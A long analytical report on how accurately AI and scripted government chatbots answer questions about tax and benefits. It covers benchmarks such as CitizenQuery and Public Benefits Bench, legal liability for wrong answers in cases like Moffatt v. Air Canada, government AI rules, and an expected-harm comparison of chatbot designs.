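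Every question in the set has an answer on GOV.UK, so a model that could answer them all correctly would have no reason to decline any. These models could not answer every question correctly, but they answered anyway. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice, either because they miss signs of an error or because they trust the system more than themselves.

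The evidence is mixed for the Open Data Institute's claim that models became less accurate when researchers made them more concise. In a second round, the researchers gave each model three example answers to imitate. Six models then scored lower and five scored higher, and the average across all 11 fell by only 0.003. Of the six models whose answers became shorter, five lost accuracy, mostly by small amounts. These results don't give public bodies a good reason to prefer long answers.

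### Limits of the benchmark

A language model wrote both the questions and the expected answers, and three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. Some of the published examples are odd. In one, an employer under 18 asks for help to pay an employee's tax refund. The expected answer is that the money usually takes up to three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details. A model that gave a clearer answer might lose marks for it.

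The questions may also be easier than real ones. Each comes from a single page, so a model shouldn't need to combine two pages to answer it, as it would for the question about moving in with a partner. The instructions also gave the models the asker's age, region and income, which people often leave out.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 models tested. It scored 0.84, higher than much larger models, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. Because the samples for the ChatGPT models were small, each mean could be off by about 0.03. ChatGPT 5.2 outscored the older ChatGPT 4o by less than that, so the result is weak evidence that newer versions do better.

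The benchmark also doesn't show whether GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than consumer assistants, as the Government Digital Service says it is. GOV.UK Chat was not among the models tested, and its 90% figure is the share of answers that met a standard, while F1@K measures how closely each answer matches a reference. An answer could score 0.87 and still fail the GOV.UK standard because it omits one condition. Since the dataset and code are public, the government could run GOV.UK Chat on the same questions and publish the result.

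### Help with US food assistance

A newer test lets models search the web and hold a conversation. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. States run SNAP under federal law, so a family can qualify in one state but not another.

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, contains 459 scenarios, 230 of which count towards the published ranking. Each scenario has about seven criteria for a reliable answer, validated by SNAP experts. One language model simulates the client, and another checks which criteria the assistant met.

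On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with 76.93%, compared with 68.1% for the leader in a study that Vals AI published in June. The score is the share of criteria met, not the share of clients who would get a fully correct answer. On a question with seven criteria, it equates to meeting between five and six. If the model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all seven 16% of the time. The real share of fully correct answers is probably higher, because a model that interprets a question correctly is likely to meet most of its criteria, but Vals AI does not report it.

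The June study also compared four ways of using the models. These are the average scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Vals AI concludes that conversation helps more than search because the assistant can ask follow-up questions, as a caseworker would. That makes sense for questions like the one about the winter fuel payment, where the answer depended on income the user hadn't mentioned. But the test may exaggerate the benefit. In the published sample conversation, a simulated client asks how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri. The client's instructions include the state's rule and several points that a good answer should cover. The assistant answers without asking anything, and the client then asks well-informed questions about deadlines and notices that a real client would be much less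 likely to know to ask.

In the same conversation, the assistant could not find out which of two federally permitted rules Missouri uses, because the answer wasn't on the state's public pages and its internal memos were behind a password. The assistant told the client this and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under either rule. That was much better than guessing. Official chatbots have an advantage here, since Missouri could give its own chatbot the memo.

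The scores may be slightly too low. On a sample of 124 criteria, the judge agreed with the experts 80.6% of the time. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed, but passed only seven that they had failed.

However, most people probably get worse help than the top score suggests, because Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per scenario and few people would wait that long. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.29% and took just over three minutes, while GOV.UK Chat takes about 11 seconds.

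### Changing answers and false premises

The CitizenQuery study set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so its results do not show whether someone would get the same answer on another day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the test looks for answers that stay "materially the same", so a change of wording alone does not count as a failure.

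Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including a chatbot that stopped giving a coherent answer. The title makes this sound more common than it seems to have been. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,500 answers from each chatbot, so a handful of failures would be a low rate if Full Fact checked them all. Still, as with New York's chatbot, a test that asks a question only once could miss an error.

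Full Fact also describes two recurring weaknesses. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, as Qwen3 did with the maternity grant in Scotland. Web search does not always prevent outdated answers. In a separate test, Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

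People also ask questions that contain mistakes. In September 2025 Which? put 40 questions to six assistants and had its experts mark the answers. One question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in £5,000 too much.

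The overall scores in that test ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. They combine accuracy with clarity, relevance, usefulness and suitable warnings, so they are not accuracy rates. The test is more than a year old, and the companies have replaced many of the models.

CitizenQuery would rarely reveal this kind of error, because its questions come from correct official pages. A scripted chatbot might handle the ISA question better than ChatGPT did. If it recognised the subject, it would display the approved text with the £20,000 limit, so it could not repeat the user's mistake, though it might not point it out.

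### What the results mean for an official chatbot

These tests don't measure the error rate of a grounded chatbot, which also depends on retrieval, routing and answer checks. They are more useful for helping a public body choose what to examine first, such as rules that differ by region, recent changes in the law and questions built on a false premise. If the chatbot's search fails to find the right page, the model may fall back on its training and make the same errors as a commercial assistant.

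The rankings are a poor guide to which model to buy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score on CitizenQuery but ranked 42nd of 50 on Public Benefits Bench, where its successor, Haiku 5.5, ranked 25th. The two tests cover different countries and measure different things, and CitizenQuery did not include the strongest models on Public Benefits Bench.

An average score may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers people get elsewhere after an official chatbot turns them away. The questions it refuses are probably harder or more personal than most, such as how to reduce inheritance tax. A commercial assistant will probably answer them, but perhaps less accurately than it answers the average question. To measure this, a public body could remove personal details from the questions its chatbot refused, put the questions to several commercial assistants and have specialists mark the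 replies.

Majithia and colleagues have also released software that generates similar questions from any government website. Staff would need to correct the expected answers before using them. The questions would come only from existing pages, so they could not reveal subjects the website doesn't cover.

None of these projects tested a scripted government chatbot, because their purpose was to evaluate general-purpose models. Those models will attempt almost any question, while a scripted chatbot usually covers one agency's subjects. Charlie, Canada's tax chatbot, could not have answered most of the 22,066 questions, and CitizenQuery excludes refusals before calculating F1@K. A scripted chatbot could therefore get the top score by answering 50 questions perfectly and declining the rest.

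F1@K could also be unfair to scripted chatbots. An approved answer has to serve everyone who asks about a subject, so it may list conditions for several groups. Each expected answer in CitizenQuery is for one imaginary person, so the extra conditions would count as unsupported claims, even if they were correct and helped the user notice something they had forgotten to mention.

A fair comparison would use real questions on a subject that both kinds of chatbot cover. Specialists would classify each response as complete, incomplete, false or a refusal, without knowing which chatbot produced it. The closest published attempt with a government chatbot is the Canadian audit of Charlie, which used six questions.

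## Who is liable when an official chatbot is wrong

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada did in 2024 after a passenger relied on a wrong answer about refunds. People who rely on a government's wrong answer usually have less protection. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, they will probably still owe the tax or lose the benefit, and often the government will at most cancel a penalty.

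### The Air Canada ruling

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family, and its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November.

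The airline refused because its policy did not cover requests made after a trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false or misleading information through a lack of reasonable care. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly misled them, and that they had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result.

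Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

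He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$20 too low. The fares and taxes listed in the ruling give a difference of C$670.88, but two of its sums are each off by C$10.)

The ruling carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court. Judges may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the ruling does not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

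Air Canada's chatbot may not have used AI. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether AI was involved. The chatbot's answer, with its link and formatting, reads like prepared text. If it was, the best-known ruling on chatbot errors concerns a scripted chatbot whose approved answer was wrong. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

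The design could still affect what counts as reasonable care. When staff approve a scripted answer that contradicts their own website, the carelessness is easy to see. A deployer whose generative chatbot gives a wrong answer could argue that it tested the system thoroughly, chose a good model and reviewed conversations every week. A claimant could reply that the deployer knew one answer in ten was wrong and released the chatbot anyway. *Moffatt* gives no guidance on which argument should win.

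The biggest obstacle to liability for official chatbots is establishing a duty of care. Rivers based that duty on the "commercial relationship" between a business and its customer, but someone who asks a tax office about a deadline is not buying anything.

### Estoppel against the US government

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement when another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer from the change. It rarely succeeds against the US government. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), which involved a mistake that a chatbot could easily make.

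Charles Richmond was a welder for the Navy until his eyesight became too poor for the job. He received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. By law, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. Before 1982 a person had to reach that limit two years in a row to lose the pension, but Congress then changed the rule to one year.

In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old two-year rule and gave him an official form stating it, which had been correct in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, and the Office of Personnel Management, which ran the pension scheme, stopped his payments for six months, which cost him $3,993.

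Seven of the nine justices ruled against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Constitution's rule that money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised it by law. Kennedy argued that if wrong advice could create a right to payment, officials who disliked a new restriction on benefits could defeat it by telling people it did not apply. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". He wrote that Congress had already set money aside for these pensions, and that the dispute was about the rules for paying it out.

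Richmond could not have argued negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, either. Congress lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence by its employees, but not for misrepresentation.

If a specialist's advice and an official form did not bind the government, a chatbot's answer probably would not either. The form was much like an approved answer that nobody had updated, so a scripted chatbot would not have helped Richmond. He also asked the wrong agency, since the Navy did not run the pension scheme. An appeals board said he would presumably have learned of the change from the agency that did, although that agency had published the outdated form. America.gov could raise the same problem, because one agency operates a chatbot that answers questions about many other agencies' programmes.

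The court left open whether estoppel might succeed in a case that did not involve a payment from the Treasury. But according to the US Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, an archived guide for government lawyers, no Supreme Court decision has applied estoppel against the government.

Congress can make exceptions, and Kennedy's opinion describes one from 1989. If someone fails to apply for Social Security because an "officer or employee" of the agency misinformed them about their eligibility, the agency can treat them as having applied on the date of the mistake. A person who was wrongly turned away in March and learned the truth in November would not lose those eight months of payments. It is debatable whether this exception covers chatbots. A claimant could argue that misinformation in a scripted answer came from the employee who approved its wording, but this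 would be harder to argue for a generated answer that no employee had read.

*Richmond* is about federal money, so it doesn't settle what New York City would owe a business owner who followed MyCity's advice. The city would no doubt have cited its warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. Regardless of what the city owed, an employer who had taken workers' tips would still be liable to the workers, because a chatbot's mistake does not cancel their rights.

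### HMRC's six conditions

British law has a broader principle called legitimate expectation. If a public body leads someone to expect certain treatment, a court may stop it from acting otherwise if that would be unfair. In tax cases, the starting point favours the government. Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014) explains that taxpayers can ordinarily expect only to pay what the law requires, and that anyone who claims a further expectation has to prove it.

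HMRC, the UK tax authority, tells its staff that wrong advice binds HMRC only if the case meets six conditions. Its internal manual calls these "stretching tests" (*ADML1300*). Suppose the owner of a second home asks GOV.UK Chat whether giving the home to her sister would lead to capital gains tax, and the chatbot wrongly answers no, as it did in one test.

| HMRC's condition | How the owner might fare |
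|---|---|
| She made it plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and what she would use it for | Badly, because the app's terms state that it does not publish advice |
| She provided all the relevant information | Doubtful, because she may not know what is relevant |
| The advice was clear, unambiguous and unqualified | The answer may be, but the app warns her to check it |
| She acted because of the advice | Probably yes, if she kept a copy |
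| She is worse off than if she had received correct advice | Yes if she would have kept the house, no if she would have given it away regardless |
| Applying the law would be so unfair that it was an abuse of power | Very unlikely |

The second condition is especially hard to meet when using a chatbot. HMRC expects people to disclose everything relevant, but users of GOV.UK Chat must agree not to enter personal data. Although they can mention a salary or the value of a house, a cautious user might leave out relevant facts.

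HMRC could also argue that the answer was not its advice, because the Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat and the model composed the answer from pages that several departments write. The same manual covers only specific advice to individual taxpayers. A generated answer is hard to classify, since the software writes it for one person but no official has considered that person's case.

HMRC's public statement on reliance is simpler. Tax Insider's *When HMRC gives wrong advice* reports that the taxpayer must have reasonably expected to rely on the advice, and that it must be very unfair for HMRC to depart from it. The statement seems to cover general guidance too, but the second condition is still hard to meet. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, describes a case that didn't involve a chatbot, in which the UK company Aozora said it had relied on a sentence in a published HMRC manual.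 HMRC later changed the sentence, and the Court of Appeal sided with HMRC.

According to HMRC's *ADML2000*, even a taxpayer who successfully claims a legitimate expectation is protected only for the past and must follow the correct rule from then on.

### Tax that was always due, and penalties

Which? concludes that users of GOV.UK Chat who act on a wrong answer will still have to pay the tax, and probably can't use the mistake to overturn a penalty, because the app repeatedly tells them to check. Which? is almost certainly right about the tax but may be too pessimistic about penalties. HMRC's six conditions determine whether its advice changes the tax bill, but a penalty often depends on whether the taxpayer took reasonable care or had a reasonable excuse, which is easier to show.

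An unrepresented taxpayer who asked the government's chatbot, read the whole answer and opened the link has arguably taken reasonable care. *Traps for the unwary* (Williamson, 2018) discusses a taxpayer who relied on faulty official guidance, was penalised by HMRC and was then cleared by a tribunal. Someone who ignored both the link and the warning would have a weaker case.

For some people, cancelling the penalty would make up for most of the harm. A landlord might underreport their profit by £1,000 because the chatbot left out a rule about expenses. At a tax rate of 20%, they would underpay by £200, and HMRC could charge up to 30% of that, or £60, for a careless mistake. The landlord owed the £200 anyway, so the wrong answer would cost them at most £60 plus interest.

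Penalty relief helps much less when people made a decision because of the answer. Cancelling a penalty would not do much for Richmond, who lost his pension by working extra hours, or for the owner in the example, who gave away a house.

Canada also treats tax and penalties differently. The Canada Revenue Agency can cancel penalties and interest after it gives incorrect information, but this does not reduce the tax itself. It is unclear whether officials would use that power for someone who had relied on the agency's chatbot despite its warnings. The Canadian ruling in *Moffatt* would probably not help a taxpayer much, since the agency is not selling them a service.

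People can also complain. An *Insight report* from the adjudicator who handles complaints about HMRC found that HMRC eventually acted fairly on one piece of unclear guidance, but took too long. HMRC did not tighten the guidance until late 2024, although the adjudicator had raised concerns many times.

### When simple answers replace the law

The cases above involve answers that were plainly wrong. In their 2020 article *Automated Legal Guidance*, US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that official tools can mislead people even when they work as intended. The article focuses on the Interactive Tax Assistant, a US tax agency tool that asks a series of questions and then gives an answer. It also covers Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, according to Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship.

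These tools return prewritten text, as Lawsky, in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, points out, so they are scripted.

Blank and Osofsky (2025) call this problem "simplexity" in their book chapter *Simplexity*. The term means that a government explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out how complex it is or changing the law to make it simpler. Suppose the town with the property tax approves the answer "You get the discount if you live alone." The law also gives the discount to someone whose only housemate is a full-time student. A resident who lives with a student concludes from the answer that she doesn't qualify and pays too much for years.

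A taxpayer who pays too much because of a chatbot's mistake would never receive a penalty or have a reason to appeal, and might never find out. Mistakes in the taxpayer's favour are more likely to be discovered, because the tax office may eventually ask for the money. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that the Interactive Tax Assistant's simplifications sometimes favoured the taxpayer and sometimes did the opposite. The tools they examined sometimes presented unsettled law as clear or left out exceptions.

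In interviews, officials who worked on such tools maintained that the information was correct, but also that people did not or could not rely on it. These positions are hard to reconcile. If an agency is confident in a text that its staff wrote and checked, it should be able to promise that nobody will pay a penalty for following it.

One objection is that the public needs simple explanations. Clint Wallace, in a reply on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, acknowledges that simplifying tax rules is the only way to make them "remotely understandable" to most people. Blank and Osofsky don't dispute the benefits of simplifying, but they want agencies to tell users when the law is unsettled or differs from the simple version, and to protect people who follow that version.

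The protection they propose depends on the kind of tool. If a statement does not depend on the user's answers, they would let people who reasonably rely on it hold the agency to it. If it does, they would allow reliance only as a defence against penalties, because the user may have entered something wrong. The town's sentence about living alone would belong to the first group. A generated answer seems closer to the second, because its wording depends on everything the person typed.

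Blank and Osofsky began studying these tools for a 2019 conference on tax law and artificial intelligence, according to another chapter of the book, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*. They later expanded the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that people may rely too much on these tools because the answers seem personal. ACUS recommended that agencies give users a dated written record of their conversation and tell them prominently if the agency might later depart from what the tool said.

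On penalties, ACUS was more cautious than Blank and Osofsky. It asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should be a defence. Its recommendations are not binding. The Federal Register's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) announced a related ACUS recommendation on public reliance on guidance written for individuals.

### Proving what the chatbot said

Any claim or defence depends on evidence of what the person was told. Moffatt had a screenshot. *Are we mad?*, an article by the accountancy firm BKL, describes the case of Kirkman, a British taxpayer who said HMRC had told him by phone that he didn't need to act. He could not give the date of the call and lost his case.

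HMRC has its own scripted chatbot, Ask HMRC, so it is possible to compare the records it leaves with those of GOV.UK Chat.

| | Ask HMRC (scripted) | GOV.UK Chat (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | HMRC prepares it in advance | A model composes it each time |
| Senior official responsible | HMRC's head of customer communication services | The Government Digital Service's director of products and services |
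| User's copy | Can print the chat or save it as a PDF | History lasts 90 days, unless the user clears it sooner |
| Government's copy | HMRC stores chats, but users do not log in | Kept for 12 months and grouped by a code linked to the user's login |

HMRC's chatbot and GOV.UK Chat each have a responsible official. HMRC can also trace an approved answer to the staff who prepared it, and it reviews content and transcripts at least every two weeks. GOV.UK Chat has a director responsible for the whole system, but nobody is responsible for the individual sentences the model writes.

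A dated archive of approved answers would be good evidence of which answers a scripted chatbot could have shown on a given day, but not of which one a particular person saw. In a March 2025 test, Ask HMRC identified the right intent for 83% of questions on subjects it covered, so it would have mishandled about one in six. A person who received the wrong approved answer would still need the transcript to prove it. The archive would help to confirm that a screenshot was genuine, because the wording should match exactly.

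Nobody can check a generated answer that way, because asking again may produce different wording or a different answer. The screenshot or the government's log may be the only proof. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* (2026) explains that people can use the UK government's web archive to find old versions of official pages back to 2012. Those pages would show what information the chatbot might have used, but not the answer it gave.

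A tax dispute can also begin after the chat records have been deleted. Suppose a landlord asks GOV.UK Chat in June 2026 about rent for the tax year that ends in April 2027. The landlord's chat history disappears in September 2026, and the government deletes its log in June 2027. The tax return is not due until 31 January 2028, and HMRC normally has a year after filing to open an enquiry.

Until then, the landlord may be able to get a copy from the government. In the privacy notice for the 2025 test version, the Government Digital Service told users that they could request their personal data and that clearing a conversation did not immediately delete it from the servers. But few people will think to ask for a record before they know there is a dispute. The simplest fix would be a button under each answer that saves the question, the answer, the date and the pages used. Ask HMRC already lets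 people save a whole chat.

### What a disclaimer can fairly do

The terms of the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, which also apply to GOV.UK Chat, exclude liability for most losses, including lost "salary, benefits or other payments" and losses caused by negligence. They do not exclude liability for fraud, for deaths and injuries caused by negligence, or for anything else the law does not allow the government to exclude. Under the terms, users should get "professional or specialist advice before doing anything" based on the content, which, taken literally, includes routine tasks such as renewing a passport.

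Disclaimers truthfully warn users that the chatbot makes mistakes. The service is also free, and users can easily check the official page. In *Richmond*, Kennedy also argued that making the government liable for wrong advice might lead to "not more reliable advice, but less advice". People who could not afford a lawyer or an accountant would lose the most. A government that had to honour every wrong answer from a chatbot might well switch it off.

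The case against telling users to check a chatbot's answers is that the people who most need the chatbot are the least able to do so. A landlord with an accountant doesn't have to rely on it, but someone who uses it because they struggle to read official guidance is told to check its answers against that guidance. Rivers made a similar point when he found no reason for Air Canada's customers to double-check its website.

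Both arguments are strong, but they concern different uses of a disclaimer. A warning that helps people decide how much to trust an answer is useful, and Blank and Osofsky themselves want agencies to explain the limits of reliance. It is unfair for a government to use the warning to make users bear all the losses from mistakes they had no realistic way of catching.

Kennedy's concern about cost applies mainly to paying benefits or giving up tax that the law requires. Cancelling penalties is much cheaper, because the government still collects everything it was owed. The Social Security exception has been law since 1989 and the agency still answers questions from the public, which suggests that a limited remedy need not stop an agency from giving advice. A chatbot could therefore display a warning such as "This answer may be wrong, so please check the linked page. If you follow the answer in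 good faith and keep a copy, we will not charge you a penalty."

Governments could make stronger promises about approved answers, because their lawyers can estimate in advance what it would cost to honour any mistakes. The lawyers can't do that for answers a model has not yet written.

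## How public bodies decide when generated answers are acceptable

The main government rules on AI in the UK, Canada, the United States and the European Union set no minimum accuracy for an official chatbot. Some require testing and others require only disclosure, and the public body using the chatbot decides how many wrong answers to accept. That decision should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, and on where people go when the chatbot can't help them.

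### What government rules require

Staff can't review a chatbot's answers before users see them, so the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for human control at other stages. Public bodies should test a chatbot fully before release, check the live version regularly and let users report problems to a person. They should not use AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. A department still has to decide whether a wrong answer about a disability benefit could cause that kind of harm.

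An appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* describes how the GOV.UK Chat team judged its own prototype. In an early test, experts rated answers without knowing whether the model or people had written them, and their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Even so, when the team later measured accuracy at 80%, it concluded that this had to improve before release. When the chatbot launched with 90% accuracy, the Government Digital Service said in *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) that careful testing "has given us confidence", which outsiders can't check as they could a target published in advance.

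In *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), the Central Digital and Data Office describes its testing framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, recommends that teams write down figures such as the maximum acceptable error rate at the planning stage. Senior officials then decide from the evidence whether to go ahead. The framework is "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and each department chooses its own figures.

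The UK is firmer about disclosure. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), central government bodies must publish a record of any chatbot that deals directly with the public, starting at the pilot stage. They can withhold details that freedom of information law would exempt. The standard is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, including local councils. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, even a central government body can meet its commitment by showing how it plans to publish.

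US federal agencies have stricter rules, but only for "high-impact" AI. In a 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things like people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must test a high-impact system before release and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

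A chatbot that only explains rules may fall outside these requirements. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls who can apply for benefits or keep them, but its list does not mention answering questions about benefits. The list also covers only agencies' decisions and actions. If a chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a payment and she never applies, the agency has arguably decided nothing. America.gov will be more likely to meet the definition once people can submit applications through it.

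Agencies also classify their own systems. OMB presumes that AI for screening job applicants is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists argues that giving agencies this much discretion makes it harder to apply the rules consistently.

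OMB's definition of AI also covers some scripted chatbots but not others. It excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a menu chatbot is exempt, while a scripted chatbot with a trained classifier counts as AI. This division is odd because a wrong approved answer does the same harm in either.

Canada's federal guide on generative AI gives departments principles, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, and lets departments decide how they apply to each use. A separate directive requires an impact assessment for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The directive would usually not cover a chatbot that gives general information.

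Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act has much heavier duties for high-risk systems, including some on accuracy. These duties will apply to most of the relevant uses from December 2027. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that explains a benefit's income limit is probably not high-risk, but one that asks for someone's income and tells them whether they qualify might be.

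| Rules | Main duty for an information chatbot | Who decides whether it is accurate enough |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook | Test before release and check regularly afterwards | The deployer |
| UK transparency standard | Publish a record | Outside its scope |
| Canada's guide | Apply general principles | The department |
| OMB's memo | Few specific duties, unless the chatbot is high-impact | The agency |
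| EU AI Act | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | The deployer, unless the chatbot is high-risk |

### Guidance, targeted support and personal advice

Financial regulators have had to decide more precisely what a firm may tell a customer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes three kinds of help with pensions and investments. Firms need its permission to offer targeted support, which became available in April 2026, or personal advice. For example, a woman of 45 with £30,000 in a savings account might ask a chatbot whether to invest it.

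| Kind of help | What it involves | What the chatbot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Facts and options, with no recommendation | "Savings don't fall with the stock market, but inflation can reduce what they buy." |
| Targeted support | A suggestion designed for a group of people in a similar position | "People with more savings than they need for emergencies could consider a fund like this one." |
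| Personal advice | A recommendation presented as suitable for her, or based on her circumstances | "You should put £20,000 into this fund." |

Alaska's courts distinguish only between information and advice, so a chatbot can say little to someone who wants to know what people like them usually do. Targeted support provides a category for such answers. It also suits a scripted design, because the firm decides in advance which suggestion each group should get. Staff can review every suggestion, and the chatbot only has to find out which group the customer belongs to.

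A generative chatbot can also explain the options, but if it adds "this fund would suit you", it may have made a personal recommendation, and a note saying "this is not financial advice" would not necessarily change that. As with Alaska's chatbot, the risk grows with each question it asks about the user's circumstances. A cautious firm would use the model for explanations and fixed text for anything that suggests a product.

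### Comparing two chatbots by expected harm

Suppose a public body expects 1,000 questions within its remit and must choose between a scripted chatbot and a generative one. These figures are illustrative, although those for the generative chatbot match GOV.UK Chat's published results.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted: answers 400 with 95% accuracy | 380 | 20 | 600 |
| Generative: answers 880 with 90% accuracy | 792 | 88 | 120 |

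Count a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as minus *h*. If *h* is 5, it takes five right answers to make up for one wrong one. The scores are:

- scripted = 380 − 20*h*
- generative = 792 − 88*h*

The generative chatbot gives 412 more right answers and 68 more wrong ones, so it is better as long as *h* is below 412 ÷ 68, or about 6.1. If a wrong answer sends someone to an office on a day it is closed, *h* might be 1 or 2. If a wrong answer costs a family a year of benefits, *h* could easily be 50, and the scripted chatbot would be much better.

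But people who get no answer usually look for one elsewhere. If they all phoned a helpline as accurate as Canada's tax agents were when auditors asked them about business tax, about 54% would get a correct answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot, then helpline | 380 + 324 = 704 | 20 + 276 = 296 |
| Generative chatbot, then helpline | 792 + 65 = 857 | 88 + 55 = 143 |

The generative chatbot now leads to more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better however large *h* is. The scripted chatbot gives only 20 wrong answers itself, but it sends 600 people to a helpline that gives another 276.

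The reversal depends mostly on the helpline's accuracy. The generative chatbot answers 480 more questions than the scripted one and gets 412 more right, or about 86% of the additional questions. If the helpline's accuracy is higher than that, the scripted chatbot does better at any *h*. With a helpline that is right 95% of the time, the scripted route produces 950 right answers and the generative route produces 906.

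Whether everyone phones matters less. If 31% of the people without an answer reach the 54% helpline and the others give up, generation is still better at any *h*. If only 10% get through, generation is better when *h* is below about 8.4.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer does equal harm by phone and on screen, and that the helpline is as accurate on these questions as on others. Neither assumption is certain. The questions a chatbot can't answer may be harder than average, but a helpline agent can ask for missing facts. Counting no answer as 0 also favors the scripted chatbot if people who give up miss a deadline.

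A public body can measure some of this before it chooses, for example by having specialists grade a sample of helpline calls and by asking people who got no answer from the chatbot what they did next. OMB similarly requires impact assessments for high-impact AI to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing processes.

### Why one average is not enough

The comparison so far uses one accuracy rate and one value of *h* for every question, but both vary by topic. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that tax expert Dan Neidle got misleading answers from GOV.UK Chat about the income limits for tax-free childcare and about capital gains tax.

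Suppose 700 of the 1,000 questions are routine, such as how to renew a permit, and a wrong answer to one of them has an *h* of 1. The other 300 are about tax and eligibility, and a wrong answer to one of those has an *h* of 10. Each chatbot's totals are the same as before, and this time nobody phones the helpline.

| | Generative: right / wrong | Scripted: right / wrong | Generative score | Scripted score |
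|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 routine questions | 600 / 30 | 288 / 12 | 570 | 276 |
| 300 tax and eligibility questions | 192 / 58 | 92 / 8 | −388 | 12 |
| All questions | 792 / 88 | 380 / 20 | 182 | 288 |

A public body that had to choose one chatbot for every question would pick the scripted one. It could do much better, with a score of 582, by using the generative chatbot for routine questions and the scripted one for the rest. The generative chatbot is 90% accurate on average, but its accuracy is 95% on routine questions and only 77% on tax and eligibility.

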